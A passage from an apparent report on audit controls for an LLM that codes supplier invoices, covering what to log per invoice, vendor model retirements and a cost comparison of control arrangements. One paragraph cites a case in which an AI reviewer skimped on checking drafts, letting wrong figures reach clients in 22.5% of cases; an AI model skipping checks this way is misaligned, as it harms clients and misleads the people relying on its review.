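| Hours to recode them all, at three minutes each | 925 | 33 |

An accountant recodes all 660 without seeing the original choice, because the company can't be sure that only scans went wrong. Staff post corrections that refer to the original entries and leave those entries in place. The auditor gets an exact date to sample around. The company stays on the old snapshot until the newer one passes again or another replacement passes, and it has eight weeks before the shutdown.

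### What to log for every invoice

ISACA, an association of IT auditors, gives the example of tracing a misclassified transaction to a particular model version and the input it received. Deloitte adds approvals to the list of things to log. For the October clean-up to work, the company needs these fields for each output:

- the invoice number and an exact copy of what the company sent, including images
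- the time, the vendor account and the region
- the model identifier requested and the one returned
- the versions of the prompt and the API, and every setting
- the vendor's request number and the full reply, including any refusal
- any confidence score, and the result of each fixed rule
- the account posted and the number of the ledger entry
- who checked the invoice, what they chose before seeing the model's answer, and why they changed anything
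- the change ticket in force and the result of that morning's suite run

The vendor's request number matters because the vendor may be able to say which requests a fault affected. The record will always have a gap because the company can't log the vendor's hidden instructions.

FloQast's *When the auditor asks how your AI got that number* describes auditors asking whether the system that posted September's accruals is the one that posted December's. FloQast sells accounting software and benefits from that worry, but the question is fair. The invoice company would answer no, and it could give the date of every switch. EY advises finance chiefs to treat AI records as evidence for a specific period and to agree on evidence standards with auditors before the books close.

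### Models that retire within the year

Many hosted models don't last much longer than a financial year. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 4.1 12 months after the date in its name, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 after 14 months. Anthropic's *Adapt to new model personas after deprecations* says the company has historically deprecated most models about a year after release. In early December 2026, no Claude model had an earliest retirement date later than 9 November 2027, so a company couldn't be certain of using one Claude snapshot for the whole of 2027. OpenAI's notice period for generally available models is six months, so a model with no retirement notice by 30 June should last until the end of the year, though OpenAI gave only three months' notice for its last GPT-4o snapshots.

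An annual cycle of testing can still work if the company and its auditor treat each version as a separate control, with its own approval and its own sample of invoices. This roughly doubles the auditor's testing in a year with one migration. Timing matters because the ICFR opinion describes the controls at year end. Customers who kept Sonnet 4.5 until it retired on 30 November 2026 had one month of records for its replacement by year end. Migrating by September gives the auditor four months of records. A company can remove the deadline only by running the model itself, since nobody else can then retire the weights.

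### Does the saving survive the controls?

The estimates below assume that staff time costs $50 an hour and coding an invoice takes three minutes. They exclude the vendor's charges, which are about $1,000 a year even with the daily runs.

| Arrangement | Main work in a year | Hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pinned snapshot | Building the suite, one prompt change, one migration | 115 | $5,800 |
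| Own open-weight model | Building the suite, half a day of engineering a week, plus a $5,000 machine | 260 | $18,000 |
| Alias with a stop rule | Building the suite, six stops with a day of hand coding each | 260 | $13,000 |
| Fixed rules | Writing the rules, clerks coding the 5% of invoices that fail them | 390 | $20,000 |
| Blind coding of 25 invoices a day | Accountant's time | 310 | $16,000 |
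| Re-performing every invoice | Clerks' time | 6,250 | $312,500 |

The alias costs more than twice as much as the pinned snapshot because the company has an unplanned migration every time the vendor points it to a new model. Six a year is a cautious guess, given that OpenAI moved chat-latest four times between June and November 2026.

The recommended combination of pinning, fixed rules and blind coding takes about 860 hours, or $43,000, including 43 hours for the October alarm. Much of that time doesn't shrink with the number of invoices. A company with fewer than about 46 invoices a day would spend more hours on these controls than on coding everything by hand. Such a company could sample fewer invoices or have a clerk do the coding.

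Even at 500 invoices a day, the estimated saving may be too high, because it leaves out the cost of building the software and handling unusual cases. Uber's *Advancing Invoice Document Processing Using GenAI* describes a system that uses generative AI to read suppliers' invoices. According to ZenML's *GenAI-Powered Invoice Document Processing and Automation* (2025), the system reached 90% accuracy, halved manual processing and cut costs by 25% to 30%. A cut of that size would save the invoice company $78,000 to $94,000, and the controls would use up about half of it. Uber's figure probably includes some human checking, so the share used up by controls may be lower. The auditor's extra hours would be an additional cost. FloQast warns that if a company can't show its system was stable, the auditor checks transactions by hand and the higher audit fee cancels out the saving.

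Skipping checks saves time only when errors are quick to repair. In *Counting the Bandages*, an AI reviewer that relied too heavily on the drafts saved 21 minutes of checking per draft but caused 135 minutes of later repair, because wrong figures reached the client in 22.5% of cases. Moving one $2,000 invoice to the right account takes a few minutes, but finding 3,000 misplaced subscriptions after year end would take weeks.

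The clerks' queue offers the best chance to cut costs over time. Northeastern University's *Learning from Accountants* (2026) argues that a system which learns from reviewers' corrections should need less help as it goes on. But if the system learned continuously, the company would be making untested changes of its own. Instead, it could combine the clerks' corrections into one prompt change a quarter, with a ticket and a test suite run each time.
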